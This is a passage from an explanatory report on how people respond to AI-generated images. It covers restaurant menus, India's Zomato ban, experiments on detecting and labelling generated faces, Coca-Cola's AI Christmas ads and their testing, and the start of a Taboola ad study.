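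The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the menus in its monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI-Generated Food Images on Menus Cause Consumer Backlash and Economic Harm*, says that the pictures made people lose their appetite and harmed businesses in Canada and the United States. The entry is weak evidence of lost sales because AI wrote its summary, which names no restaurant, and the explanation below the summary refers to "potential economic harm".

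Some restaurant owners who use the pictures told Hughes that AI saved them time and money in a difficult industry. Ed Reynoso, who owns a Cuban restaurant in Maryland, told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that some of the backlash baffled him. He responded to the charge that AI takes people's jobs by saying he had only made a funny flyer. The tamale on one of his flyers was real; he had photographed it himself and put it on an AI-generated background.

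Advertisers were making food look better than it was long before AI. Sataua (2026) points out in *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* that, with AI, the advertised meal no longer has to exist. A perfect picture might annoy customers more than a flawed one, because it raises expectations that the kitchen cannot meet.

blogTO's *I compared AI food photos at the 2026 CNE* (2026) compared six dishes at the Canadian National Exhibition, an annual fair in Toronto, with advertising pictures that looked AI-generated. Two dishes, a fried chicken ice cream sandwich and kimchi fries, came fairly close to their pictures. A chicken gyro came without the onions and sauce in its picture, and a churro dessert had no full-sized Oreos.

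The other customers did not seem to care. They queued for popular dishes, ate them and moved on to the next stall. The writer suggests that people go to the fair for novelty and do not expect the food to look perfect. Watching a queue is also a weak method, since anyone put off by the pictures would not be in it.

### What customers bought

Better evidence about what customers do comes from India. In late 2023, the country's two largest food delivery apps, Zomato and Swiggy, gave restaurants tools for generating pictures of dishes. After customers complained that such pictures were misleading, Zomato banned them on 18 August 2024, while Swiggy continued to allow them.

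*Generative AI Content Governance and Market Outcomes* (Dai, Li and Telang, 2026) estimates the effect of the ban using purchases on both apps from March 2024 to February 2025. It compares the change in sales at Zomato restaurants with the change at Swiggy restaurants over the same months, so anything that affected both apps equally, such as a public holiday, should cancel out. After the ban, orders at Zomato restaurants rose by 10.4% and revenue by 9.3%, relative to Swiggy restaurants.

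This does not mean that banning the pictures made Indians order 10% more food. Some customers switched from Swiggy to Zomato, and each order that moved counted twice in the comparison, as a gain for one app and a loss for the other. News coverage of the ban may also have drawn people to Zomato. But publicity alone does not explain the results well. Zomato's advantage was greatest over Swiggy restaurants whose pictures got the highest scores from software that detects AI-generated images. It largely disappeared when the comparison was limited to Swiggy restaurants that used the same pictures on both apps.

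Dai and colleagues think that customers trusted Zomato's pictures more after the ban. They did not measure eeriness, so some customers may instead have found the AI-generated pictures unpleasant. The pictures on Swiggy that looked most AI-generated did score lower for visual appeal, even though they matched the names and descriptions of the dishes better. But most of the extra orders came from people who had not used the restaurant before. This fits the trust explanation, because new customers have to rely on the pictures to know what the food looks like.

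## Realistic faces: what changes when viewers are told an image is AI-made

People looking at a stranger's portrait usually have nothing to compare it with, and in several experiments they could not tell AI-generated faces from photographs. The best known is a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), Nightingale and Farid's participants did no better than chance and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy than the real ones.

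The higher trust in AI-made faces is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the uncanny valley. Under that version, a face just short of human should put people off, and even one that passes completely as human should be received no better than a real one. The result does not refute Mori, though, because a face can look trustworthy and still seem a little odd.

The most likely explanation is that these faces were unusually average. They came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. In a GAN, one neural network makes faces and another is trained to distinguish them from photographs. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, explain that most real features are close to average and that training reinforces this, so a GAN tends to produce average faces. Such faces seem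 familiar, so people may take them for real. Ramaswamy and Chockler add that people often find AI-generated faces more attractive for the same reason.

*Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* found a similar result with dental patients' faces. AI-enhanced pictures scored 69.2 for attractiveness on average, while real photographs taken after treatment scored 53.9. Most participants (63.2%) mistook the AI-enhanced pictures for real ones. But if the AI also gave the patients better smiles, the gap in scores is partly due to their teeth.

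### Talking avatars of scientists

A German experiment tested moving faces, for which Mori expected the uncanny valley to be deeper. In early 2024, each of 491 adults watched a one-minute video of an AI-generated presenter explaining a gene therapy for colour blindness. The presenter was either realistic or more cartoon-like, and either a man or a woman. The videos had no AI label, so the experiment compared only the presenters' appearance.

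People rated the realistic presenters higher than the cartoon-like ones for expertise, integrity and good intentions, although the researchers had predicted that people would trust the cartoon-like ones more. The differences were small, with realism accounting for 1% to 4% of the variation in the ratings after allowing for other factors such as trust in science.

The researchers concluded that they had found no uncanny valley. That fits the trust ratings, but the experiment could hardly have found one because it compared only two levels of realism, and detecting a dip between two peaks takes at least three. The "highly realistic" presenters scored only 2.9 out of 5 for realism with viewers, so they may not have looked human enough to reach the valley. The researchers also did not ask viewers to rate how eerie the presenters were.

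### How often people can spot a generated face

Recent tests of how well people detect AI-generated images disagree widely. Gray and colleagues showed people faces from StyleGAN3, a late GAN, one at a time. Ordinary participants caught only about 30% of the generated faces, which is worse than guessing. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), which used newer images, 165 people tried to separate photographs from images generated by Midjourney and got 54% right. Knowing the person may not help much, since *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports the same difficulty with familiar faces.

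People did well in a much larger test, correctly telling photographs from AI-generated portraits 85% of the time on average. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked 1,664 adults to judge 20 portraits each between August 2025 and January 2026. Half were photographs, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. The researchers gave each generator a real photograph, had it write a prompt for recreating the picture, and then ran that prompt.

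The choice of pictures probably explains much of this disagreement, as it did for food. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, while Kim and Kim tested two generators' recreations of 70 photographs. Kim and Kim's participants first practiced on four portraits with feedback, and they had chosen to play what was partly a game, with a score at the end. People who enjoy spotting fakes may have been more likely to take part. The 85% result shows that "people cannot tell" is too sweeping, but it is not an estimate of how often the public notices AI-generated portraits.

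The participants who did best tended to say they had looked at texture or noticed a painting-like appearance. These cues match the smooth skin and excessive polish that people complain about in AI-generated advertisements. Kim and Kim did not ask whether participants also found these qualities eerie.

People also mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, a follow-up using the same portraits, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that people correctly identified 84.7% of the AI-generated faces but called 14.3% of the real ones AI. At that accuracy, someone who saw 100 portraits, ten of them AI-generated, would catch eight or nine of the ten but also suspect about 13 of the 90 real photographs, so most of the pictures they suspected would be real.

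The follow-up also tested 19 AI models. The most accurate, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, got 92.8% right, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified every generated face but also mislabeled 23% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

### What a label does to the eyes and the brain

When viewers cannot tell how a picture was made, a label may be their only information. Mitrevska and colleagues put false labels on some pictures to separate the label's effect from the picture's, and recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements.

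Before the main experiment, 169 people rated 320 faces made with versions of Stable Diffusion on a scale from definitely human to definitely AI. The researchers selected the 82 faces that people reliably judged to be AI-made. The main experiment used 120 AI-generated images, so some faces must have appeared more than once or come from outside the selected set.

Thirty people with an average age of 26 then took part in a laboratory experiment. Each saw 240 faces, half AI-generated and half photographs from a research database. Some faces had no label, and others had a small white box in the corner reading "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". Both labels appeared on both kinds of face, so some labels were false. Each face stayed on the screen for four seconds. An eye-tracker recorded where participants looked, and a cap with 64 electrodes recorded their brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography,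 or EEG).

The researchers looked at three EEG signals, which they measured in microvolts (millionths of a volt). The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Signal | Time after the face appeared | Usual interpretation | AI face compared with real face | Clearest effect of a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 200–350 ms | Noticing something unexpected | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.11) | 0.19 for a true label (−0.03 to 0.40) |
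| P3 | 300–500 ms | Revising a first interpretation | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.04) | 0.17 for a false label (−0.02 to 0.36) |
| Late positive potential | 400–800 ms | Emotional engagement | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.07) | 0.08 or less |

Mitrevska and colleagues suggest that people first notice a label and then react if it does not fit the face. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The uncertainty ranges for the two larger label effects both include zero, so there may have been no effect. The signal most closely tied to emotion hardly changed.

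The eye movements gave clearer results. Participants' eyes stopped at about 4% more places when an AI-generated face had a label, but labels made almost no difference to this number for real faces. Each stop was about 5% shorter with a label, and total viewing time stayed about the same. Some of the extra stops may have been glances at the label itself, since the count included the whole image. Those glances would not explain why the increase was larger for AI-generated faces, but the two sets of pictures also looked different. The photographs had white backgrounds and grey clothing, while the AI-generated faces had pastel backgrounds and smoothed skin.

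The paper says that observers cannot tell an AI-generated face from a real one, but the researchers had picked AI-generated faces that people could recognise as AI-generated. They also asked participants after every image whether AI had helped to make it. The paper does not report the answers, which would have shown directly whether people could tell and whether they believed the false labels.

The experiment suggests that a label changes how people look at a face, but it cannot show whether the label makes the face less likeable, less trustworthy or eerier, because the researchers did not ask about this. In an earlier study by Anna Eiserbeck and colleagues, which Mitrevska and colleagues discuss, participants saw real photographs and were led to believe that some were AI-generated. When they believed a smiling face was AI-generated, much of the usual early emotional response disappeared,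 but their response to angry faces did not change.

### Profile pictures with true and false captions

*Perceptions of AI-Generated Profile Pictures* (Long, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which the journal *Cyberpsychology* accepted in May 2026, reports an experiment from December 2023 in which 817 US adults were asked what they thought of portraits. The researchers started with professional stock photographs of 12 people and used the app Remini to generate a new portrait of each. Every participant saw three of the 12 people, either all in photographs or all in AI-generated portraits. The researchers captioned the images as either generated by an AI tool from real photos of the person or taken by a company called Stunning Headshots. They assigned the captions at random, so about half of the participants saw false ones.

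Participants rated the quality of each picture on a seven-point scale. The published estimates imply these average scores:

| | Caption credits a photographer | Caption says AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 5.27 | 5.07 |
| AI-generated portrait | 5.42 | 5.32 |

People slightly preferred the AI-generated portraits, scoring them 0.21 points higher than the photographs when averaged over both captions. But they scored pictures of both kinds an average of 0.15 points lower, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, when the caption said they were AI-generated. When both kinds were captioned honestly, the AI-generated portraits still scored 0.06 points higher, but that gap is too small to mean anything in a sample of this size.

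Believing that AI made a picture can lower people's opinion of it even without any visible fault. Real photographs scored about 0.2 points lower when they were falsely captioned as AI-made than when they were credited to a photographer, a drop at least as large as the one for AI-generated portraits. But every picture in the experiment had a caption, so some of the gap may come from the photographer's credit raising scores rather than the mention of AI lowering them.

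Neither the picture's origin nor the caption clearly changed how participants rated the person's attractiveness, warmth, honesty, competence or other qualities. Long and colleagues estimate that they had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points on these nine-point scales, so they could have missed a smaller one. Remini's 2023 portraits may also differ from what newer generators produce. People might react more strongly if they thought the person had tried to hide the use of AI, which the captions did not suggest.

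### Labels on art

A headshot has a practical purpose, while people often value a painting partly for who made it. About half of Americans told Pew they would like a painting less if they learned that AI had made it, but this figure doesn't measure how much less they would like it.

Experiments on art labelled as AI-made give mixed results. Mitrevska and colleagues cite research in which people rated visual art and poetry lower when they thought a machine had made it, although they could barely tell which works were machine-made. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Messingschlager and Appel in which naming an AI as the artist did not reduce people's appreciation of the same pictures. Neither review reports how much an AI label lowers ratings of paintings on average. The 0.15-point drop for headshots is a poor estimate of that effect, because participants were partly judging whether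 the pictures were suitable for professional use.

A lower rating also does not always change what people do. Long and colleagues describe a study of short videos in which disclosing that AI was used lowered viewers' opinion of the quality but did not reduce engagement.

### Differences between viewers

In Kim and colleagues' analysis, accuracy at spotting generated faces fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell faster with age on phones than on computers, perhaps because small screens hide details. The age difference helps explain why so many young people in the YouGov survey thought they could spot AI content, since they do seem to be better at it, at least for portraits.

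Confidence doesn't reliably predict how well people detect AI. Kim and Kim found that more confident people were usually more accurate, but Mitrevska and colleagues cite an earlier study of faces in which the people who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

Gray and colleagues found that "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces, caught 41% of the generated faces, compared with about 30% for other people. About five minutes of training on typical faults in generated faces improved both groups by a similar amount, which suggests that super-recognisers notice something other than those faults. The skill may be limited to faces, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found that people who are good at detecting AI-generated faces are not necessarily good at detecting AI-generated voices.

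People also react differently to the same label. In Long and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they knew little about AI rated both the AI-generated portraits and the person lower when the caption disclosed the portraits' origin. Those who said they knew a lot rated both higher. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they asked about knowledge only after people had rated the pictures. People who say they know a lot about AI may also like it more, which could explain their higher ratings.

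The uncanny feeling itself may vary even more between people. In *Uncanny or Not?*, Waters (2025) studied comments posted on Reddit's autism forum between 2020 and 2024 by people who described themselves as autistic, keeping the 57 most detailed of 180 relevant comments. Some commenters said they had never felt the uncanny valley effect, and one of them had not known it existed until they watched a video about it. Another commenter, who also had trouble recognising faces, wrote, "I sometimes find real people uncanny". One person first felt the effect when they saw an AI-generated video.

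Waters reports that only 24.6% of the writers experienced the usual effect, but online comments cannot show how common it is among autistic people in general, and the study had no non-autistic comparison group. Only two writers (3.5%) described discomfort with AI-generated content in particular. The sorting of comments is also doubtful in places. In one comment used as an example of finding real faces more disturbing than artificial ones, the writer says they find robots funny.

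The comments are more useful as descriptions of what some people feel. A controlled experiment that Waters cites gives firmer evidence of a group difference. Feng and colleagues showed 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic children aged five to eight faces altered to vary in realism and eye size, and only the non-autistic children showed an uncanny valley effect. The faces were not made with today's image generators.

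### Prejudice or useful information?

People who give the same picture a lower score when it is labeled as AI-made may be prejudiced against AI. But they may also be responding to something they reasonably care about, such as whether a portrait shows what a person really looks like.

The lower quality scores for real photographs falsely captioned as AI-made don't prove that participants were prejudiced against AI. Participants had no way of knowing that the caption was false, and one of the four statements in Long and colleagues' quality score was that the picture accurately represented the person. Someone who believes that AI invented the portrait has good reason to doubt that statement, even if they have nothing against AI.

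The average rating of the people in the pictures did not fall, which is also evidence against a broad prejudice, since prejudice should have lowered that rating too. Participants who said they knew little about AI did rate the person lower, so the average may hide some prejudice. Or these participants may have suspected that the person was using AI to look better than in real life.

Research on writing offers some support for the information explanation. Long and colleagues describe a study in which readers rated AI-written and human-written poems about equally, except for emotional first-person poems, where an AI label lowered ratings more. It makes sense to care who wrote such a poem, because a reader may value it as an account of something the writer felt.

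Mitrevska and colleagues cite another study, which used profiles of Airbnb hosts. People trusted a profile less when they thought AI had written it, but only if they believed they were reading a mixture of human and AI-written profiles. A fixed dislike of AI should have lowered trust whether or not they believed the profiles were mixed. But people who think they are reading a mixture may compare the profiles, which could bring out a prejudice they would not otherwise show.

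As a first check for portraits, other researchers could use the data Long and colleagues have published to see whether the AI caption mainly lowers agreement that the picture is accurate, or also lowers agreement that it is "a good photo". A drop only in agreement about accuracy would favour the information explanation. If people also thought it was a worse photo, prejudice would be more likely, although some may think a good photo has to be accurate.

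## Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements, 2024 to 2026

Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advertisements drew fierce complaints online, yet they earned the top score in the best-known viewer test two years in a row. The people who complained generally knew that the company had used AI, while most people in the viewer tests seem not to have known. In a caption experiment, researchers decide which viewers learn that AI made a picture, but nobody controlled who knew it about these advertisements.

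Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas films remake *Holidays Are Coming*, a 1995 advertisement in which red Coca-Cola lorries drive through snowy towns at night. The company kept showing the original at Christmas, with small changes, for decades. Vadukul's *Coca-Cola’s Holiday Ads Trade the ‘Real Thing’ for Generative AI* describes three commercials from 2024 as a tribute to the original.

Coca-Cola released a new version of its Christmas advertisement on 3 November 2025. Marketing Dive, a trade publication, describes Santa Claus opening a bottle and lorries lighting up the places they pass, while polar bears, penguins, puppies and rabbits watch. According to Creative Moment's *Coca-Cola’s effort looks decent, but are the AI grinches silenced?* (2025), a tiny team worked through more than 70,000 clips in a month, using OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo 3 and Luma AI.

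That way of working helps explain why the lorries keep changing, the film's best-known fault. In ordinary computer animation, artists build one model of a lorry and use it in every shot. A video generator makes each clip from scratch, so the lorry can come out slightly different every time, and the editors have to find clips that match.

### What viewers complained about

Some complaints were about how the films looked. Creative Bloq's *Coca-Cola's AI ad just ruined Christmas... again* points out that in the 2025 version the lorries change from shot to shot and a fireplace has no chimney opening. The people on screen were a bigger problem in 2024. Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola seems to have learnt its lesson from the 2024 Christmas ad* (2025) calls them "glossy, vacant" and says the company dealt with the uncanny valley by replacing them with animals.

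Mori's idea fits the glossy people well but the lorries poorly. A lorry that changes shape is a continuity error, which may strike a viewer as careless but not eerie.

Replacing the people with animals gives a rough test of how much the human faces mattered. If they had caused most of the anger, it should have faded in 2025. But Creative Bloq's *What brands can learn from Coca-Cola's terrible AI Christmas ad* described the backlash as even stronger the second time. This is only the impression of a design website whose writers plainly disliked the film, but people were clearly still angry after the human faces were gone.

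Other complaints were about the decision to use AI. One person quoted by Creative Bloq asked, "If Coca Cola can't 'afford' to use real artists, who can?!" Others declared Pepsi the artists' soda, and VnExpress' *Coca-Cola slammed again for ‘soulless’ AI-generated Christmas ad* reports that some called for a boycott. A restaurant owner can say that AI made a menu affordable, but few people will accept that from a company as large as Coca-Cola.

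A top YouTube comment on the 2024 film called it "the most soulless commercial possible", and people used the word again in 2025. It could describe a dead-eyed face, a film that no artist drew, or a company trying to save money at Christmas. In tests, viewers who did not know that AI was used rarely said anything similar, so the word probably has more to do with knowing about the AI, or disapproving of it, than with the pictures themselves.

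In MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad*, Andrew Tindall of System1, a company that tests advertisements, said that people may start to spot odd details once they know AI made a film. Tindall gave the examples of Santa's fingers and lorry wheels that seem to slide on ice.

### The company's defence

VnExpress quotes Pratik Thakar, Coca-Cola's head of generative AI, as saying that people had criticised the craftsmanship in 2024 and that it was now "ten times better". He added that the company could not please everyone, but that the work was worth continuing if most consumers liked it.

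The company had less to say to people who objected on behalf of artists. In Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions* (2025), Thakar says real musicians performed and sang the music, and people still supplied the ambition and direction. Coca-Cola's *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025) likewise says the technology keeps human creativity "at the core". Neither statement answers the objection that the company should have hired animators.

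The company's case for AI also rested on speed and cost, which may have made matters worse. ContentGrip's *Coca-Cola’s AI holiday ad sparks backlash again* reports that Manolo Arroyo, the chief marketing officer, confirmed that AI had made production cheaper and cut it from a year to a month. Anyone who already suspected the company of saving money at artists' expense would take this as an admission.

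Coca-Cola also relied on its own tests. Executives told Marketing Dive that the 2024 film had passed the company's benchmarks for Christmas advertising. Food Dive's *Why Coca-Cola keeps pushing the limits of generative AI despite backlash* says that the AI version "scored off the charts" with consumers and that this encouraged the company to continue. Neither account gives the scores, so the public evidence comes from outside firms.

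### What viewer panels thought

System1 shows advertisements to a panel, records the emotions people report, and converts them into a star rating meant to predict how much an advertisement will help a brand grow. The 2024 film got 5.9 stars. According to System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* (2025), this is the highest possible score, and the 2025 version got it too.

Nobody told the 2024 panel that AI had made the film. According to MediaPost, the most common responses were "excited" and "uplifted", and 3% of viewers reacted with contempt, the only negative emotion recorded. One viewer wrote that it looked AI-generated, and another agreed. Tindall says in Powell's *A Coke and a (weirdly perfect) smile* that no one reacted negatively "or even mentions AI", which is a slight exaggeration.

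In 2025 a few of System1's viewers criticised the AI, but the vast majority treated the film as a charming cartoon about woodland animals watching lorries go by. The viewers' ratings resemble the unlabelled ratings in the portrait experiments. They show that people can enjoy the film, which is evidence against the idea that most viewers find it eerie, but they are much weaker evidence that people approve of how Coca-Cola made it.

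The ratings come close to showing how people react to unlabelled AI films, but the films may have carried a notice. The 2024 film showed the words "Created with Real Magic AI" in small text for a few seconds near the beginning. The Grocer reports the same words on the 2025 film, yet System1 praises Coca-Cola for not mentioning AI in it. Some versions may have had no notice, or System1 may have missed it, in which case ordinary viewers could easily have missed it too.

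The top score is also weak evidence of whether AI improved or harmed the advertisement. LBB (2023) reports that the version without AI had already earned the maximum in 2023. All three films could still have scored 5.9 if viewers had liked the remake somewhat more or less. The maximum is not rare at Christmas. System1's *Re-Airs Reign Supreme in the 2025 Holiday Ad Rankings* lists at least six American advertisements with that score, including films for Dunkin' and Sephora.

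The remake's familiarity also makes its high score harder to interpret. The remake kept the lorries, the snow, Santa and the music, and some people may not have noticed that the film was new. System1 credits the result to these elements more than to technology. The score is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to an AI-made advertisement for something they had never heard of.

Two other testing firms reported good results. iSpot tested a 65-second version from 2024 called "Silver Santa" and classed 65% of viewers' sentiment as positive and 8% as negative. In the same test, 68% of viewers said they would probably buy the drink, eight points above the usual figure for soft drinks. Zappi's *Emotional Ads, Classic Characters and AI* (2025) named the 2025 film among that year's top performers.

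Young viewers were a clear exception. System1's *4 Festive Themes from 2025* (2025) reports that the film rated 5.9 stars by the general public got only 2.2 from Gen Z men and 2.5 from Gen Z women. Their most prominent complaint was that AI had made it, and some wanted brands to pay "actual artists". The year before, iSpot had also found a notably weaker response among viewers aged 16 to 20. These results agree with Gallup's finding that adults under 30 are the most negative about AI in advertising, and they come from young people who had watched the ads.

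These scores do not measure how much of the dislike was due to AI. System1 does not report what Gen Z viewers thought of the original version, and they may care less about a 1995 advertisement than people who grew up with it. It also does not say how many Gen Z viewers it surveyed. The firm collected over 30,000 responses to more than 200 Christmas advertisements, or roughly 150 for each, and a Gen Z group drawn from a panel of that size would be small. But the gap is more than three stars on a scale that stops at 5.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone unless the groups were tiny.

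### What the software counted

Several companies also used software to measure the tone of online posts about the 2025 film. *Everybody's talking about the controversial Coca-Cola Christmas ad* (John, 2025) reports a count by Sprout Social, which sells tools for managing social media. Hello Warrant's *Coca-Cola Leads 2025 Christmas Ads Conversation Despite Mixed Reception* reports a larger count by the same company. Marketing-Interactive gives results from the media-monitoring firms CARMA and Truescope.

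| Count | Number of posts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprout Social, smaller count | 38,752 | 61% | Not given |
| Sprout Social, larger count | Nearly 50,000 | 37% | Not given |
| CARMA | Not given | 10.2% | 32% |
| Truescope | Not given | Not given | 1.5% |

Sprout Social's two figures for positive posts, 61% and 37%, cannot both be simple shares of the same growing set of posts. In the smaller count, 61% would be about 23,600 posts, while 37% of the larger count would be at most 18,500. Even if every additional post had been hostile, the positive share would still have been about 47%.

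The company may have changed its method, its list of sites or its dates between the two counts. Or it may leave neutral posts out of the percentage, as some sentiment scores do. Both figures could then be right, but only if no more than about 27% of all posts in the smaller count were positive. Decision Marketing's *Coke AI ad triggers mass debate but most still love it* (2025) based its headline on the 61% figure, and the headline would be wrong under this second explanation.

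Coca-Cola's score fell by 24 points, while that of the British department store John Lewis, which had the second most posts, fell only from 87% positive to 83% as posts about its advertisement rose from 13,000 to nearly 21,000. A general change in the software's method would probably have moved both scores by a similar amount, which suggests that such a change does not fully explain Coca-Cola's fall. Online opinion of its film may really have worsened as more people joined in.

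The larger count covers posts on X, Reddit and Facebook from 8 October to 18 November. It starts almost four weeks before the film came out, so some of the earliest posts must be about something else. These are probably few, because Sprout Social found that discussion of Christmas advertisements rose by 930% after 1 November.

CARMA found a different pattern. Before the launch, 23.8% of conversations were positive and 31.4% were negative. Afterwards, the negative share was almost unchanged at 32%, but the positive share had fallen by more than half. The film seems to have replaced praise with argument and comment, so "a wave of hostility" would be a poor description of the change. The number of hostile posts could still have risen sharply, because the same share of a much larger conversation is more posts.

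Truescope classed 93.8% of posts as neutral, 3.1% as mixed and 1.5% as negative. Another 1.5% suggested that Coca-Cola had sought the controversy for publicity. Most of the neutral posts discussed AI in advertising generally or mentioned the 2024 campaign. The figures may understate how many people minded, because a furious person who shares a news story about the backlash without comment has written a neutral post. These percentages could come from as few as 65 posts, one of them negative, or from many thousands.

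### Why the results disagree

Panel members watch the whole film because a company has asked them to, and then report how they feel. Few of them are thinking about AI, whereas people who comment on YouTube have usually heard about the controversy. The monitoring software then mixes these comments with news reports, jokes and remarks from marketing professionals. So most viewers could have enjoyed the film even though most of the comments below it were hostile.

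The panel may not represent the public, so its response is not a reason to ignore the critics. About half of Americans told Gallup that they feel negative about businesses using AI to create advertisements, and many of the System1 viewers who liked the film might say the same if asked. System1 could check this by telling a random half of its panel beforehand that AI had made the film, provided scores weren't capped at the top of the scale.

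The firms also have a commercial interest in their findings. System1 and iSpot both end their reports by inviting companies to book a demonstration, and System1's main lesson, that brands should stick with familiar material and test how people feel about it, suits its business. The monitoring companies get publicity when newspapers repeat their figures. These interests don't make the numbers false, and System1 did publish the poor Gen Z scores, but firms choose which results to publicise and how much of the method to explain. Creative Bloq has the opposite interest, since many of its readers are designers whose work AI could replace.

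### Does AI suit the advertisement?

Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee, who study marketing at the University of Mississippi, propose that "AI-ad theme match" explains why people accept AI in some advertisements and object to it in others. *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed*, the university's announcement of their 2026 study in the *Journal of Interactive Advertising*, describes a strong match as one where the campaign would not work without AI. With a weak match, AI only does a job that people could have done, and viewers may feel that the company took a shortcut.

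The main examples of a good and a poor match between AI and its task both come from Coca-Cola. In 2023, the company's Create Real Magic website let fans make AI-generated art with its logo. The reason for using AI was obvious, because producing thousands of different pictures for thousands of people would have been nearly impossible without it. The 2025 Christmas film is the poor match, because human animators could have made it.

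The idea fits the complaints about artists well. The advantages Coca-Cola described, such as speed, lower cost and making several versions for different countries, mostly help the company, not a person watching one version on television. Coca-Cola also said the campaign was about authentic human connection, which made AI an especially awkward choice.

The comparison between the two campaigns is weak evidence for the theory, though. Create Real Magic attracted people who wanted to play with an image generator and make their own pictures. The Christmas film reached people who had not asked for AI, and it altered an advertisement they were fond of. It also came two years later, when people had seen far more AI-generated material. Any of these differences could explain the reactions, and the university's announcement gives no figures from the study that would separate their effects.

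Two other cases are hard to reconcile with the theory. System1's panel liked the Christmas film despite the poor match, so the theory can apply only to people who know or suspect that a company used AI. Tindall mentions a Google advertisement for the 2024 Summer Olympics that promoted AI as a product feature. AI was central to the advertisement, yet Google withdrew it after heavy criticism. AI was the product there and not necessarily the tool that made the pictures, but the example suggests that a clear reason for including AI is not enough if people dislike what it is for.

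Choi and Magee also think that some of the unease comes from the uncanny valley. Magee describes a conflict between a viewer's quick emotional reaction and the later thought that a machine is pretending to feel. This resembles the explanation that people find machines uncanny because they dislike machines that seem to have minds. That explanation would apply better to an AI-generated picture of a hungry child, one of their examples, than to a penguin watching a lorry.

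McDonald's also released an AI-made Christmas film, in the Netherlands in December 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Coca-Cola And McDonald’s Learn The Hard Way* (2025) groups it with Coca-Cola's and says it failed to create any excitement. The film's title called Christmas "the most terrible time of the year", so viewers could have disliked the joke even if people had made the pictures. McDonald's also had nothing like Coca-Cola's much-loved lorries. System1 argues that decades of goodwill protected Coca-Cola and that lesser-known brands would take a bigger risk by using AI.

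Magee expects people to get used to AI in advertisements, as they did to computer-generated effects in films. So far, the surveys show little sign of this among young adults, who have become more worried about AI since 2024.

### The 2026 films

Kelly's *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (2026), published in Marketing Dive on 19 November, reports that the company's new "Enjoy Joy" films show family and friends taking part in seasonal activities. Coca-Cola says in its press release, *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), that it made two versions, one for a general American audience and one for Hispanic viewers.

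Coca-Cola has not explained the change. The press release does not mention AI, either to say that the company avoided it or to comment on the earlier films. In it, Stacy Jackson, a vice-president at Coca-Cola North America, says only that people look forward to the brand's contribution to the season, whether a familiar tradition or "something entirely unexpected".

*Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA y pone el foco en lo humano* (2026), an article in the Spanish trade magazine Reason Why, reports that Coca-Cola did not use AI this time, after a lukewarm public response in the previous two years, and that a team led by the agency Ogilvy created the film. The link between the decision and the public response is the magazine's interpretation, and the article quotes nobody at Coca-Cola who confirms it.

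The 2026 campaign also differs less from 2025's than "pivot" suggests. The 2025 campaign already included "A Holiday Memory", a film about a busy mother, alongside the two AI remakes. The 2026 campaign also keeps the lorries, with six real ones touring more than 28 American cities until 20 December 2026. The press release covers only the United States, so it does not rule out an AI-generated film in another country.

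## Online advertisements in live campaigns: what people click

System1 asked its viewers to watch Coca-Cola's film, but most online advertisements get far less attention. They appear beside an article that someone came to read, and the reader clicks or scrolls on. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, studied how readers responded to such advertisements when the images were AI-generated.

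The authors work at the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard. Their data came from Taboola, an American company that places advertisements on sites such as NBC News and USA Today. Taboola also supplied the image generator, so it had a commercial interest in the result. AdNews' *Study* (2026) says Taboola commissioned the research, but the paper describes a collaboration.

Taboola opened its free tool, GenAI Ad Maker, to all English-language advertisers on 12 July 2023. Advertisers describe the picture they want and pick from several versions made with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, so the worst pictures probably never reached the public.

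### The sibling ads

Only about 6% of Taboola's advertisers tried the tool that summer. They may have been better or worse at advertising than the rest, or sold things that more people wanted, so comparing all AI-made advertisements with all the others would be a poor way to measure the pictures' effect.

Exner and colleagues looked instead for "sibling ads", which the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign and linked to the same web page. They included only groups with at least one AI-generated image and at least one human-made image. A firm selling gazebos, for example, might upload three photographs and generate a fourth picture to see which did best. The researchers stopped counting clicks for a whole group as soon as one of its ads stopped running. Otherwise, the successful ads, which advertisers tend to keep running, would have contributed more days of data.

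The study found 4,633 individual sibling ads, in 1,186 groups averaging 3.9 ads each. MediaPost's *Almost Human AI* and other trade reports describe "matched pairs", but only about a quarter of the ads had AI-generated images, whereas half would have in a set of pairs.

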